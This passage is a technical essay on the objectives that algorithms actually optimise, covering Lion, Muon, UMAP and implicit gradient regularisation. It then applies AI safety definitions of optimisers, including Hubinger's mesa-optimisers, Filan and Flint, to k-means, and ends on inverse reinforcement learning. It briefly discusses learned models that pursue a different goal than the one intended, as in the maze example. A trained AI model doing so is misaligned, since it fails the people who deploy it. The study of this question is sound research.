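Average linkage builds a tree of clusters by starting with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly merging the two clusters whose members are most similar on average. It had been in use since the 1950s, and in 2016 Sanjoy Dasgupta's *A Cost Function for Similarity-Based Hierarchical Clustering* proposed a way to score a whole tree. Each pair of items contributes its similarity times the number of items in the smallest cluster that contains both. Lower scores are better, and a tree scores low if it joins similar items early, while the clusters are small.

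*Approximation Bounds for Hierarchical Clustering* (Moseley and Wang, 2017) defines the revenue of a tree by multiplying each pair's similarity by the number of items outside the smallest cluster containing both, then summing over all pairs. The cost is the same sum, but counts the items inside that cluster. For n items, the cost and revenue of any tree add up to n times the total similarity, so a tree with the lowest cost also has the highest revenue. Moseley and Wang proved that average linkage always produces a tree with at least a third of the maximum revenue.

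The theorem is weak evidence that average linkage optimises revenue, because a random tree meets the same bound on average. Suppose a program splits the items in two at random, then splits each part at random, and so on. For any pair of items, each other item has a one-in-three chance of separating from the pair before the pair itself splits. The expected revenue is therefore at least a third of the maximum, even though the program doesn't use the similarities. Average linkage may do much better on real data, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

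### Lion, an algorithm found by search

A program search at Google found Lion, a method for training neural networks, so there was no designer's purpose to consult. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the search, which started from AdamW, a standard training method, and made random changes to single statements. It kept the programs that trained small models to the best accuracy or perplexity on held-out data. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Even without its redundant statements, the winning program contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, and it computed the sign of a number by dividing the number by the square root of its square.

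The simplified version is short. Let w be the network's weights, g the gradient of the training loss f, and m a running average of past gradients. Each step computes

$$u = \operatorname{sign}(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1) g), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2) g,$$

where η is the learning rate and the defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. The sign applies to each weight separately, so u moves every weight by the same amount, however large or small its gradient. The term λw, called weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero.

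In plain gradient descent, weight decay with coefficient λ is equivalent to adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the loss f. This equivalence fails for Lion, which takes the sign of its update before adding the decay. A separate group at the University of Texas at Austin, Chen, Liu and colleagues, showed in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, As Lyapunov Predicts* (2024) that Lion instead minimises f subject to every weight staying between −1/λ and 1/λ.

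The bound follows from the update. Each entry of u is at most 1 in size, so if ηλ is less than 1, the new weight is at most $(1-\eta\lambda)|w| + \eta$ in size. If |w| is at most 1/λ, the new weight is too. If |w| is larger, each step multiplies its excess over 1/λ by at most 1 − ηλ.

Chen, Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with the loss $(w_1 - 1.5)^2 + w_2^2$. For a small learning rate, the table shows where $w_1$ should end up under Lion and under plain gradient descent with the same decay.

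| λ | Lion's bound, 1/λ | Final w₁, Lion | Final w₁, gradient descent with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Any amount of weight decay shifts the solution in gradient descent, but in Lion, decay changes the solution only if the bound it places on the weights excludes the minimum, in which case the weight stops at the bound.

### Lion's Lyapunov function

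A rule that chose the signs in u at random would keep the weights inside the same bound, so the bound alone doesn't show that Lion minimises anything. The value of f also doesn't fall at every step, because the running average can move the weights in a direction that increases f for a while. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore needed a different Lyapunov function, one that includes the running average as well as the weights.

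The idea is easiest to see in continuous time, in the special case where u depends only on m. The weights then move at the rate $\dot{w} = -\operatorname{sign}(m) - \lambda w$ and the average at the rate $\dot{m} = \gamma(\nabla f - m)$, where γ is the speed at which the average forgets old gradients. Inside the bound, let

$$H = \gamma f(w) + \lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda\, w \cdot m,$$

where $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of m's entries. Differentiating H gives two terms containing $\nabla f$, which cancel, and leaves

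$$\dot{H} = -(\gamma + \lambda)\left(\lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda\, w \cdot m\right).$$

The bracket cannot be negative while every weight is within 1/λ, so H never rises. For any fixed w, the minimum of H over m is γf(w), so minimising H is equivalent to minimising f within the bound.

The full version of H has an extra constant to account for the current gradient's role in u. Chen, Liu and colleagues found H by starting from inequalities they knew held and "working backwards with some guesswork", and they say they still lack a physical intuition for it. The guarantee is weaker in discrete steps because Lion's steps stay the same size near a minimum. With a fixed learning rate, Lion therefore gets only within a certain distance of a solution.

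Finding such functions may become more routine. *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (2026) presents a computer-assisted procedure that turns an existing convergence proof into one based on a Lyapunov function. The procedure reproduced several known results and found four new proofs, one of which led to a new algorithm.

### Checking the recovered objective

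Chen, Liu and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 with weight decay λ = 10, and after about 200 steps all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1. With λ = 20 the weights settled within ±0.05, and with no decay they kept growing. The bound also held for a larger ResNet, a vision transformer and the language model GPT-2.

These checks confirm the bound, which follows from the arithmetic for any loss. A more informative experiment varied λ on the image data. If Lion solves the constrained problem, the final training loss should stay level as λ grows, until the bound starts to exclude the best weights. As predicted, the loss started to rise only once λ passed about 0.56.

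The constraint matters only if the weights get near it. Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings*, proved that if λ is at most 1/(2ηT) for a run of T steps, Lion approaches points where the slope of the plain loss is zero. By their Lemma 1, weights that start close enough to zero are then at most ηT in size, no more than half the limit of 1/λ. The same code can therefore have the plain loss as its objective in one run and a constrained loss in another, depending on one setting.

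Chen, Liu and colleagues find it surprising that a random search produced an algorithm with such a tidy objective, and they leave open whether this was a coincidence. It may be partly because Lion inherited the constraint from AdamW, where the search began. AdamW already had the weight-decay term and divides each gradient average by a measure of its typical size. A similar analysis suggests that AdamW solves the same constrained problem, but according to *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), it lacks a Lyapunov function, so nobody can prove that it converges.

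### Muon and what the objective is good for

Once researchers know why Lion has its constraint, they can change the constraint by replacing the sign function. If the replacement divides the whole vector by its length, the weights stay within a ball. If it returns zero for small entries, Lion adds a penalty that favours solutions with many zero weights.

*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) showed that Muon, a newer training method, belongs to the same family. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix, and its counterpart to the sign function sets the nonzero singular values of the averaged gradient to 1. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. With weight decay of strength λ, Muon minimises the loss subject to the largest singular value of each weight matrix being at most 1/λ. More exactly, it converges to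 points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for this constrained problem, if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the gradient noise vanishes.

For weights outside the bound, Muon's Lyapunov function is their distance from the bound. A second function applies to weights inside it. In a small example, the loss spiked near step 2,000 while the second function kept falling. Someone who watched only the loss might have concluded that the method had stopped optimising. When Chen, Li and Liu trained ResNet-18 with λ = 2, the singular values fell within the bound of 0.5 after about 400 steps and stayed there. The bound also held for language models with up to 300 million parameters.

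Knowing the hidden constraint also suggests how to remove it. Cautious weight decay, a one-line change, applies the decay only to weights that the rest of the update is already moving towards zero. Chen, Li and colleagues used new Lyapunov functions to show that the modified methods optimise the original loss. They also trained a one-billion-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens, and the table gives its loss on held-out text.

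| Weight decay | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.65 | 2.51 |
| Cautious | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Same share of weights, chosen at random | 2.82 | 2.73 |
| None | 2.70 | 2.62 |

The improvement from cautious decay cannot come only from removing the constraint, because switching off weight decay also removes the constraint and gives worse results than ordinary decay. Chen, Li and colleagues point to a secondary effect, which is that cautious decay keeps moving towards smaller weights among solutions with equally low loss.

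### The extra term in gradient descent

Gradient descent seems to be the one case where the objective is beyond doubt, because every step follows the slope of the loss. But the steps have a finite length, so they leave the smooth path of steepest descent. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that for a loss E and learning rate η, the steps stay closer to the smooth path for a slightly different loss,

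$$\tilde{E}(w) = E(w) + \frac{\eta}{4} \lVert \nabla E(w) \rVert^2 .$$

The extra term comes from finding the smooth motion that lands on the same points as the gradient descent steps. Over a time η, continuous motion down the gradient of E differs from a single straight step by $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2$ times the Hessian times the gradient. The extra term cancels this difference, leaving an error of order η³ per step.

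For $E = \tfrac{1}{2} a w^2$ with ηa = 0.2, a gradient step multiplies w by 0.8. Smooth descent for the same time multiplies w by 0.819 on E and by 0.803 on $\tilde{E}$.

Barrett and Dherin's term penalises steep parts of the loss surface. It is zero wherever the slope is zero, so it doesn't change which weights minimise the loss. But in a large network, many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and the term can affect which of them training reaches. In a model with two weights whose product has to match a target, larger learning rates led to flatter minima with smaller weights.

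Other training methods have other extra terms. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, studied gradient descent with momentum, which adds up past gradients with weights that shrink by a factor β per step. It behaves approximately like plain gradient descent with learning rate η/(1 − β) on the loss

$$E(w) + \frac{\eta\beta}{2(1-\beta)^2} \lVert \nabla E(w) \rVert^2 .$$

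With β = 0.9, the coefficient is 45η, compared with 2.5η for Barrett and Dherin's term at the same effective learning rate. The sign of the effect can also differ between methods. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) found that the extra terms in Adam, on which AdamW is based, typically work against reducing the gradient's size. Cattaneo and Shigida found a similar effect from AdamW's memory but not from Lion's, which they suggest may partly explain why models trained with Lion often do better on new data.

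Barrett and Dherin's formula holds only for moderate learning rates. In the one-weight example with ηa = 2.5, each gradient step multiplies w by −1.5, so w grows in magnitude without limit, while smooth descent on $\tilde{E}$ still takes w to zero. Gradient descent diverges in this example when the curvature exceeds 2/η. Neural networks often train with their highest curvature near 2/η, a regime called the edge of stability, where the weights oscillate along the direction of highest curvature but the loss still falls in the long run.

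*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) tested the formula in this regime. Neither the plain loss nor Barrett and Dherin's modified loss predicted the path of gradient descent, but a different description, the central flow, did. Most of the departure from smooth descent came from the oscillations, which push the weights towards regions of lower curvature. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the central flow as smooth descent on the loss, restricted to the region where the greatest curvature is below 2/η. It uses a formal calculation to derive this flow as the limit of gradient descent on a loss with a main part and a second part that shrinks towards zero.

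The central flow describes the average path and leaves out the oscillations. *Edge Flow* (2026) compares it with another smooth model, called Edge Flow, on a small image network. Both models predicted the training loss well, but only Edge Flow reproduced gradient descent's overshoot when it first reaches the edge of stability.

On this account, the learning rate has a similar role to weight decay in Lion. It sets the speed of training, but it also limits which weights the procedure can settle on. The loss in the training script is correct but doesn't include this limit.

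### UMAP's published loss

UMAP is a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data, such as the gene activity of thousands of cells, as a flat map. It first gives each pair of data points a similarity $\mu_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which is zero unless one point is among the other's nearest neighbours. It then moves points around on the map, where each pair has a similarity $\nu_{ij}$ that falls with distance. The published loss is

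$$L = -2\sum_{i<j} \left[ \mu_{ij} \log \nu_{ij} + (1-\mu_{ij}) \log(1-\nu_{ij}) \right].$$

The first term pulls similar points together, and the second pushes dissimilar points apart. L is lowest when every $\nu_{ij}$ equals $\mu_{ij}$.

Going through every pair would take too long, so the program uses samples. It picks pairs with probability $\mu_{ij}$ and pulls them together. For each pair, it also picks q points at random from all n (five by default) and pushes the pair's first point away from them. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out the average effect of this sampling. With $d_i$ for the sum of point i's similarities, they obtained the effective loss

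$$\tilde{L} = -2\sum_{i<j} \left[ \mu_{ij} \log \nu_{ij} + \frac{(d_i+d_j)\,q}{2n} \log(1-\nu_{ij}) \right].$$

UMAP's attraction between points matches its published loss, but its repulsion is far too weak, because each point is pushed away from only a few randomly chosen points, however many there are. On data from cells of the worm *C. elegans*, the weight on repulsion should average 0.9999, but its largest value in the effective loss, the one UMAP actually optimises, was 0.0043.

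With so little repulsion, UMAP loses most of the information in the similarities. For a pair with a repulsion weight of 0.0043, the effective loss is lowest at a map similarity of 0.96 if the data similarity is 0.1, and at 0.995 if it is 0.9. The map therefore shows little more than which points are neighbours. Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this by reversing the similarities on the worm data, so that each point's most distant neighbour counted as its closest. The map looked much the same, and if anything slightly better.

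One toy experiment ran UMAP on 1,000 points drawn from a two-dimensional ring, so the data needed no compression, and used the points' original positions as the starting map. UMAP still narrowed the ring's band almost to a line. The published loss, where lower is better, was 70,235 for this map and would have been 62,959 for a layout with all the points infinitely far apart.

In a second version, they computed the data similarities with the map's own formula, which made the original ring the exact minimum of the published loss. Minimising this loss would have left the points in place, but UMAP moved them, and the loss rose from 224,584 to 331,666. The ring also became wider, as the effective loss predicts. Each point in this version is similar to many others, so the repulsion weight is about 0.5, which is too high for close pairs and too low for distant ones.

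Even the effective loss is the exact objective only of a slightly modified UMAP. UMAP pushes the sampled point away from the random point but leaves the random point where it is. The push on point i from point j therefore has a weight proportional to $d_i$, while the push on j from i has a weight proportional to $d_j$, so the average update fails the symmetry test unless $d_i = d_j$. Dividing each point's movement by its own $d_i$ would make the pushes symmetric but the pulls asymmetric. Damrich and Hamprecht obtained an exact objective by moving the random point too, which made little difference to the maps.

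Correcting the code to match the published loss would make UMAP worse. Damrich and Hamprecht cite earlier work in which Böhm and colleagues tried to minimise that loss more faithfully and the points flew apart. Almost all pairs are dissimilar, so at full strength the repulsion overwhelms the attraction. UMAP's sampling weakens the repulsion enough to bring the two roughly into balance, and Damrich and Hamprecht suggest that this balance, rather than the theory behind the similarities, explains UMAP's success.

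Damrich and Hamprecht also recorded the losses during a run on the worm data. The published loss rose for much of the run while the effective loss fell. Recording them increased the running time from 511 to 1,995 seconds, because it meant going through every pair of points. UMAP, like the k-means loop, doesn't need to compute its loss, so a user could run it for years without noticing that the published loss was rising.

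## Definitions of an optimiser, applied to k-means

The k-means loop, like UMAP, runs without computing the quantity it lowers. Whether it counts as an optimiser depends on the definition. AI safety researchers have proposed several definitions, mostly to determine whether a trained neural network is an optimiser. K-means is a useful test for these definitions because its workings are fully known, so if two definitions classify it differently, the difference must come from the definitions.

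### Search with a stored objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, gives the definition that others mostly respond to. Under this definition, an optimiser is a system that searches a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. A trained model that fits this description is a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

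This definition excludes things that merely bring about a result. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't run an algorithm. The optimiser was the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. *Utility ≠ Reward* draws the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where training selects a program because it earns high reward, but the program may have other goals or none.

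The bottle cap example first appeared in Daniel Filan's blog post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, where he credits Abram Demski with the idea. Filan was arguing against definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity would be much lower without the system. His other counterexample was his liver. Without it he could not earn any money, but it seems wrong to say the liver is optimising his bank balance.

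Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, some parts of a k-means program are optimisers and others are not. The loop is not an optimiser of the within-cluster sum of squares, W, because it doesn't represent W. The assignment step is an optimiser of each point's distance separately, because it searches among the centres for the nearest one. An outer program that keeps the best of several runs is an optimiser of W, although it searches only a handful of groupings and most of the reduction in W happens in the loop.

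The definition also doesn't depend on how well a program performs. A program that labels the points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 at random ten times, computes W each time and keeps the best result is an optimiser of W, but it has a 27% chance of finding the best grouping. The k-means loop finds that grouping from any two different data points as starting centres.

K-means resembles the bottle cap in that Lloyd did the minimising on paper and the loop only carries out the result. But the loop improves a grouping step by step, whereas a bottle cap holds water where it already is. Filan counts gradient ascent as optimisation because he can tell that each iteration improves its objective a little. By that reasoning k-means counts too, since the two-part proof shows the same thing from the pseudocode. Filan hoped for a definition that people could check from source code without running the program,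 but in a later review of his post he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

### Why look inside at all

Hubinger explained the choice of an internal definition in a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP. He wanted to estimate how often training produces optimisers. Training tends to favour some internal structures over others, for example simpler ones, so estimating whether it will favour optimisers requires knowing what an optimiser looks like inside. He didn't think definitions based on behaviour were necessarily wrong.

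Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, so behaviour might be easier to predict than structure. Hubinger agreed that it selects this way but pointed out that models with the same behaviour in training can behave differently afterwards. In his example, a model learns to solve small mazes that have a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, it might go to the exit or to the arrow. We can't tell which from its behaviour in training, because the arrow and the exit were in the same place.

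This is a good argument for examining a program's workings, but it doesn't show that the objective has to be stored in them. The proof that k-means lowers W also relies only on the workings. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that their real concern is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for it. K-means is a small piece of evidence that search is not necessary, because the loop steadily lowers W without comparing two groupings.

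### Code that skips the objective

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, challenged the requirement of a stored objective with one line of Python:

```
y *= 1.5 - x * y * y / 2
```

Repeating this line brings y closer to 1/√x. For x = 4 and a start at 0.3, y becomes 0.396, then 0.470, then 0.497, approaching 0.5. The line is Newton's method for making |x − 1/y²| zero. That objective was used to derive the update, but the program runs the update without computing the objective.

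The commenter also compared two ways of training a language model. One uses a Python program with an explicit loss function, and the other uses specialised hardware that makes exactly the same weight updates without representing the loss. The two would produce identical models, but only the Python program would meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* describes a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (y² − 2)². One line computes this objective, but the program never uses the result, because the slope alone determines the next estimate and when to stop. Without that line, the program would give the same answer but would no longer compute an objective.

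K-means is a stronger counterexample than the inverse square root, because it never increases W, wherever it starts. With x = 4 and a starting value of 0.8, the Python line first moves to 0.176, which raises |x − 1/y²| from about 2.4 to 28, and then approaches 0.5. Starting from 2, it diverges.

The commenter guessed that Hubinger and colleagues wanted to rule out objectives invented after the fact, which can be made to fit any process. The commenter suggested accepting an objective only if one can deduce it fairly directly from how the process works, without simulating the whole run. This test rules out "rounds left to run", because finding it means running the loop, but accepts W, because a few lines of algebra lead from the two steps to the sum of squares.

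The phrase "fairly directly" is the weak point of this repair. Finding a Lyapunov function for Lion took guesswork, and UMAP's published loss turned out not to be the one it lowers. If the test is whether someone has already worked out the objective, Lion became an optimiser only when that analysis appeared. A better test would require that a short derivation exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Finding the derivation would then confirm that a system is an optimiser, but failing to find one would not prove that it isn't.

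### A variable with the wrong name

Even a stored objective can be misleading. On AXRP, Filan described a badly written maze program in which the variable `my_utility` holds a function that favours long paths, and `my_maximizer` holds a function that actually minimises. The program applies `my_maximizer` to `my_utility`, so it finds the shortest path through the maze.

Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of the function in `my_utility`. Someone whose tools revealed the variable names but not the code would conclude the opposite. The objective therefore depends on what the program does with a stored quantity.

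Filan then asked about optimisers that don't fully succeed, which is most of them. He said their objective could be either the function with the right label or whatever the program ends up optimising, and he did not know of a third option. Hubinger replied that he was looking for a good description of the mechanism, and that his term covers only models with a reasonably coherent search process and objective.

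K-means suggests a third option, which is to check what each step does. W is the loop's objective because each step lowers it or leaves it unchanged, even though the loop has no label for W and often misses W's minimum. An inspector can establish this without looking at names or at the final result. The same approach gives the right answer for Filan's program, where each comparison favours the shorter path.

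### Changing the objective

Another proposal requires an optimiser to be retargetable, meaning that a small, identifiable change makes it optimise a different objective. This came up in a LessWrong discussion of transformers that carry out gradient descent on one fixed loss. A program can minimise many functions if it computes the gradient of whatever function it receives, but not if one function's gradient is written into it. A critic argued that calling the second kind of program an optimiser is empty, since any program optimises some function if one can choose the function afterwards.

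Flint treats retargetability as a separate property, which optimising systems have in varying degrees. A tiny change to a robot's memory will make it move a vase to a different spot, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different place in a valley. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

Replacing the mean with the median in k-means changes the objective, in one dimension, from W to the sum of unsquared distances. The table shows the groupings that the mean and median versions reach on the points 0, 1, 2, 3, 12, 13, 14 and 42, with starting centres at 12 and 13. It gives the value of both objectives for each grouping, using means as centres for W and medians for the sum of distances.

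| Loop | Final groups | Sum of squares | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| With means | {0, 1, 2, 3, 12, 13, 14} and {42} | 233.7 | 36 |
| With medians | {0, 1, 2, 3} and {12, 13, 14, 42} | 637.8 | 35 |

Each loop reaches the best possible grouping by its own objective, so changing one word retargeted the program. The Bregman divergences provide many more targets, and switching to any of them takes one edit.

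However, the edit works only because someone already knew that the median minimises the sum of plain distances. The loop cannot take a new objective and derive the matching step from it. With several coordinates, the change takes two edits. The median of each coordinate minimises the sum of city-block distances, which add up the differences along each axis, so the assignment step must compare city-block distances too.

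Reversing the objective shows the limit more clearly. A program can list all 31 ways to split the six points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 into two groups, score each by W and return the lowest. If it returns the highest instead, it finds a grouping with the worst possible W, 154. The equivalent edit to k-means is to assign each point to its farthest centre. From starting centres at 0 and 1, the edited loop reaches the groups {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}, then swaps their labels in every round and never stops. Each assignment step raises W to 604 and each mean step returns it to its minimum of 4, so the two steps work against each other and the edited loop is not an optimiser of anything obvious.

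In the LessWrong discussion, a participant suspected that there is no sharp cutoff between modifying a program and creating a new one. The examples were a network that switches between three objectives according to its prompt, and another that switches when someone alters an internal parameter. A separate proposal measures the change by the length of its description. A system is then an optimiser if, for a wide range of objectives, the instructions for modifying it are much shorter than a description of a suitable system from scratch. A toaster fails this test because its parts are of little use for anything but toast. One reader objected that a chess program full of chess-specific rules might fail too, and the proposer replied that its planning algorithm could be reused for other games.

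By this measure, k-means barely passes for closely related objectives, because the whole loop is only five lines long and modifying it saves little work over writing a new one. It fails for most other ways of scoring a grouping. Retargetability is therefore better understood as the range of objectives a system can switch to, which is narrow for k-means.

### Returning to the same place after a disturbance

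Flint's own definition of an optimising system covers any system, regardless of what it represents, that tends to move from a broad range of starting states (the basin of attraction) to a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. The program for the square root of two meets this definition because it would still arrive at the same answer if someone used a debugger to overwrite its current estimate in the middle of a run. Billiard balls don't meet it because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap doesn't either, because the water only stays where it is, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

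On the six points, k-means meets the definition comfortably. The loop reaches the best grouping from 28 of the 31 starting groupings. The other three pair a low number with a high one, as in {0, 12} and {1, 2, 10, 11}, which puts both means at 6. Every point is then equally far from both centres, so the loop cannot separate them, but moving either centre by 0.1 leads it to the best grouping. The loop also recovers from disturbances after it has settled. If the centre at 11 is moved to 1.5, it returns to 11 within two rounds.

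Flint allows several target states, and they don't have to be good ones. A ball in a valley with more than one low point is an example. In the earlier rectangle example, the best grouping and the one with 100 times its W both belong to the target set. An earlier definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Flint discusses, does consider quality, by measuring how unlikely an equally good result would be to arise by itself. Random labels would give the six points their best grouping one time in 32. But this calculation assumes that we score groupings by W, so we can't use it to discover the objective.

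Under Flint's definition, however, k-means is not an optimiser when it runs on the noisy, high-dimensional data that Lederman and colleagues studied. Almost every partition of that data is a stopping point, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin, as with the bottle cap. The same code can therefore be an optimiser on some data and not on other data. This is consistent with Flint's approach, because he applies the definition to a whole physical system, which here includes the computer and the data.

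Flint's definition also covers processes that have no known objective of the usual kind. For example, it covers the one-dimensional self-organising map because the map can settle into a predictable arrangement. The definition therefore helps predict where a system will end up, but it doesn't identify what the system improves along the way.

### Comparing with what would have happened otherwise

The definitions that Filan criticised compare a system's results with what would happen if the system were missing or scrambled. K-means usually meets these definitions, because W would be higher if the starting centres stayed where they were. But, as in the example of the liver and the bank balance, a hospital's k-means program might also count as an optimiser of its patients' health if doctors used the clusters to choose treatments.

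In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argued that such definitions can also miss real optimisers. He adapted a thought experiment from moral philosophy in which a person chooses to do something that a standby mechanism would otherwise have made her do. A similar case for k-means is a computer that runs the loop, but would run a slower program with the same result if the loop were missing. W is then no lower than it would have been without the loop, so the loop no longer counts as optimising W, although every step is the same as before.

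### Verdicts on k-means

| Definition | Does k-means optimise W? |
|---|---|
| It searches using a stored objective (Hubinger and colleagues) | No, but a program that keeps the best of several runs does |
| Its objective follows from its workings without a full simulation (the LessWrong repair) | Yes |
| Each iteration improves the objective (Filan's reason for counting gradient ascent) | Yes, apart from ties |
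| A small change gives it a different objective (retargetability) | Only for a narrow range of objectives |
| It reaches a small target set from many starts, despite disturbances (Flint) | It is an optimising system on well-separated data but not on very noisy data, and the definition doesn't mention W |
| W would be higher without it (the kind of definition Filan criticised) | Usually, unless a backup would do the same job |

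The disagreement between the first two rows is about words. People on both sides would predict the same clusters for any data and starting centres, and agree that the loop never computes W. The hospital and backup cases are also about words, since they change what counts as optimising without changing what the loop does.

Other differences between the definitions correspond to different behaviour. Given extra time after the loop has stopped, a program that can compute W for whole groupings could try moving single points and might find a better grouping, while the loop would keep the same grouping however long it ran. A retargetable program will optimise a new objective after a small edit, whereas reversing one comparison in k-means makes it swap labels forever. Flint's definition lets us predict what happens when someone moves a centre during a run.

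Hubinger's maze example concerns behaviour in new situations. Knowing whether a system stores an objective is less useful for predicting that behaviour than knowing the rest of its mechanism. A lookup table of k-means results for a thousand datasets would match the loop on those datasets but contain no result for any other. A copy of the loop that also computed W and discarded it would match the original on every dataset.

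## Inferring an objective from behaviour alone

Anyone who can read the k-means loop can work out which quantity its steps lower, but an observer who sees only the groupings a program returns has much less evidence from which to infer an objective.

K-means with two clusters can stop at three different groupings of the points 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, depending on where it starts. The table shows how many of the 36 possible pairs of data points, used as starting centres, lead to each grouping when ties go to the left-hand centre. The last column gives another rule that would produce the same result.

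| Grouping | W | Starts | Another rule that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6, 9, 10} | 26.17 | 6 | Try every grouping and keep the lowest W |
| {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 9, 10} | 27 | 20 | Cut the sorted list in half, with any odd point on the left |
| {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {9, 10} | 28.5 | 10 | Cut at the widest gap |

If the program returns the last grouping, the observer might conclude that it splits data at the widest gap and has done so perfectly. But the program might instead be minimising W and have stopped 9% above the minimum. K-means often stops further above the minimum than that.

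A system's behavioural objective is the one an observer would ascribe to it from its behaviour alone. After this one run, the widest gap and W are both candidates, and the observer can't choose between them without a view on how competent the program is.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the policy and tries to recover the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes the observed policy is optimal and characterises all the reward functions that would make it so.

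That set always includes degenerate solutions. A reward of zero for every action makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Early methods avoided this by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but they still assumed that the policy was optimal, or close to it. An observer who made that assumption about k-means would have to reject W as the objective after seeing the grouping with a W of 28.5.

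People also fall short of their goals in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore treated behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. They proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy.

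K-means has many such pairs. In this table, an objective is a score that a perfect planner would make as high as possible.

| Objective | Planner |
|---|---|
| Low W | Improves the labels and the centres in turn |
| Zero for every grouping | Ignores the objective and runs the k-means loop |
| 1 for the grouping that the loop would return, 0 for the rest | Picks the highest score |
| −1 for the grouping that the loop would return, 0 for the rest | Picks the lowest score |
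| High W | Works against its objective at every step |

All five pairs return the same groupings for every dataset and every start, so further runs cannot distinguish them. In this respect the problem is worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. Doubling a reward function is harmless because it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Two reward functions may agree in the situations observed so far and differ elsewhere, but an observer can distinguish them by watching a perfect planner in more situations.

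### Why simplicity does not settle it

The usual remedy for too many explanations is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs come close to this limit, because each takes only a few extra instructions to build from the policy. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether someone wants a thing and pursues it sensibly or wants the opposite and plans perversely. The argument depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which a very short program outputs the sensible pair.

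They also conjectured that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, so Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. A reasonable account of human planning would have to include many details about biases, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and centuries of work have not produced a simple formula.

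The conjecture fails for k-means. W takes one line to write down, and "improve the labels and the centres in turn" takes another, so the sensible pair is about as short as the loop. It is still tied with the other pairs, though, and the observer needs an assumption to break the tie. Ruling out constant objectives, and objectives defined by what the loop returns, removes the middle three rows of the table. To remove the last row, the observer must also assume that the program is not working against its own objective. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They infer that people must share some, because people often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong.

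### What behaviour can still reveal

Behaviour reveals much more about the objective under a fixed assumption about the planner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) characterises exactly what an observer with unlimited data could recover under several such assumptions.

A perfect planner's behaviour shows which actions are best in each state, but not how much better they are. A noisily rational planner chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's advantage over the others, so how often it makes a particular mistake also shows how much worse that action is. If the observer knows how noisy the planner is, there are still two kinds of change to the reward function that the observer can't detect.

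One of them, potential shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, these amounts cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no later action can change.

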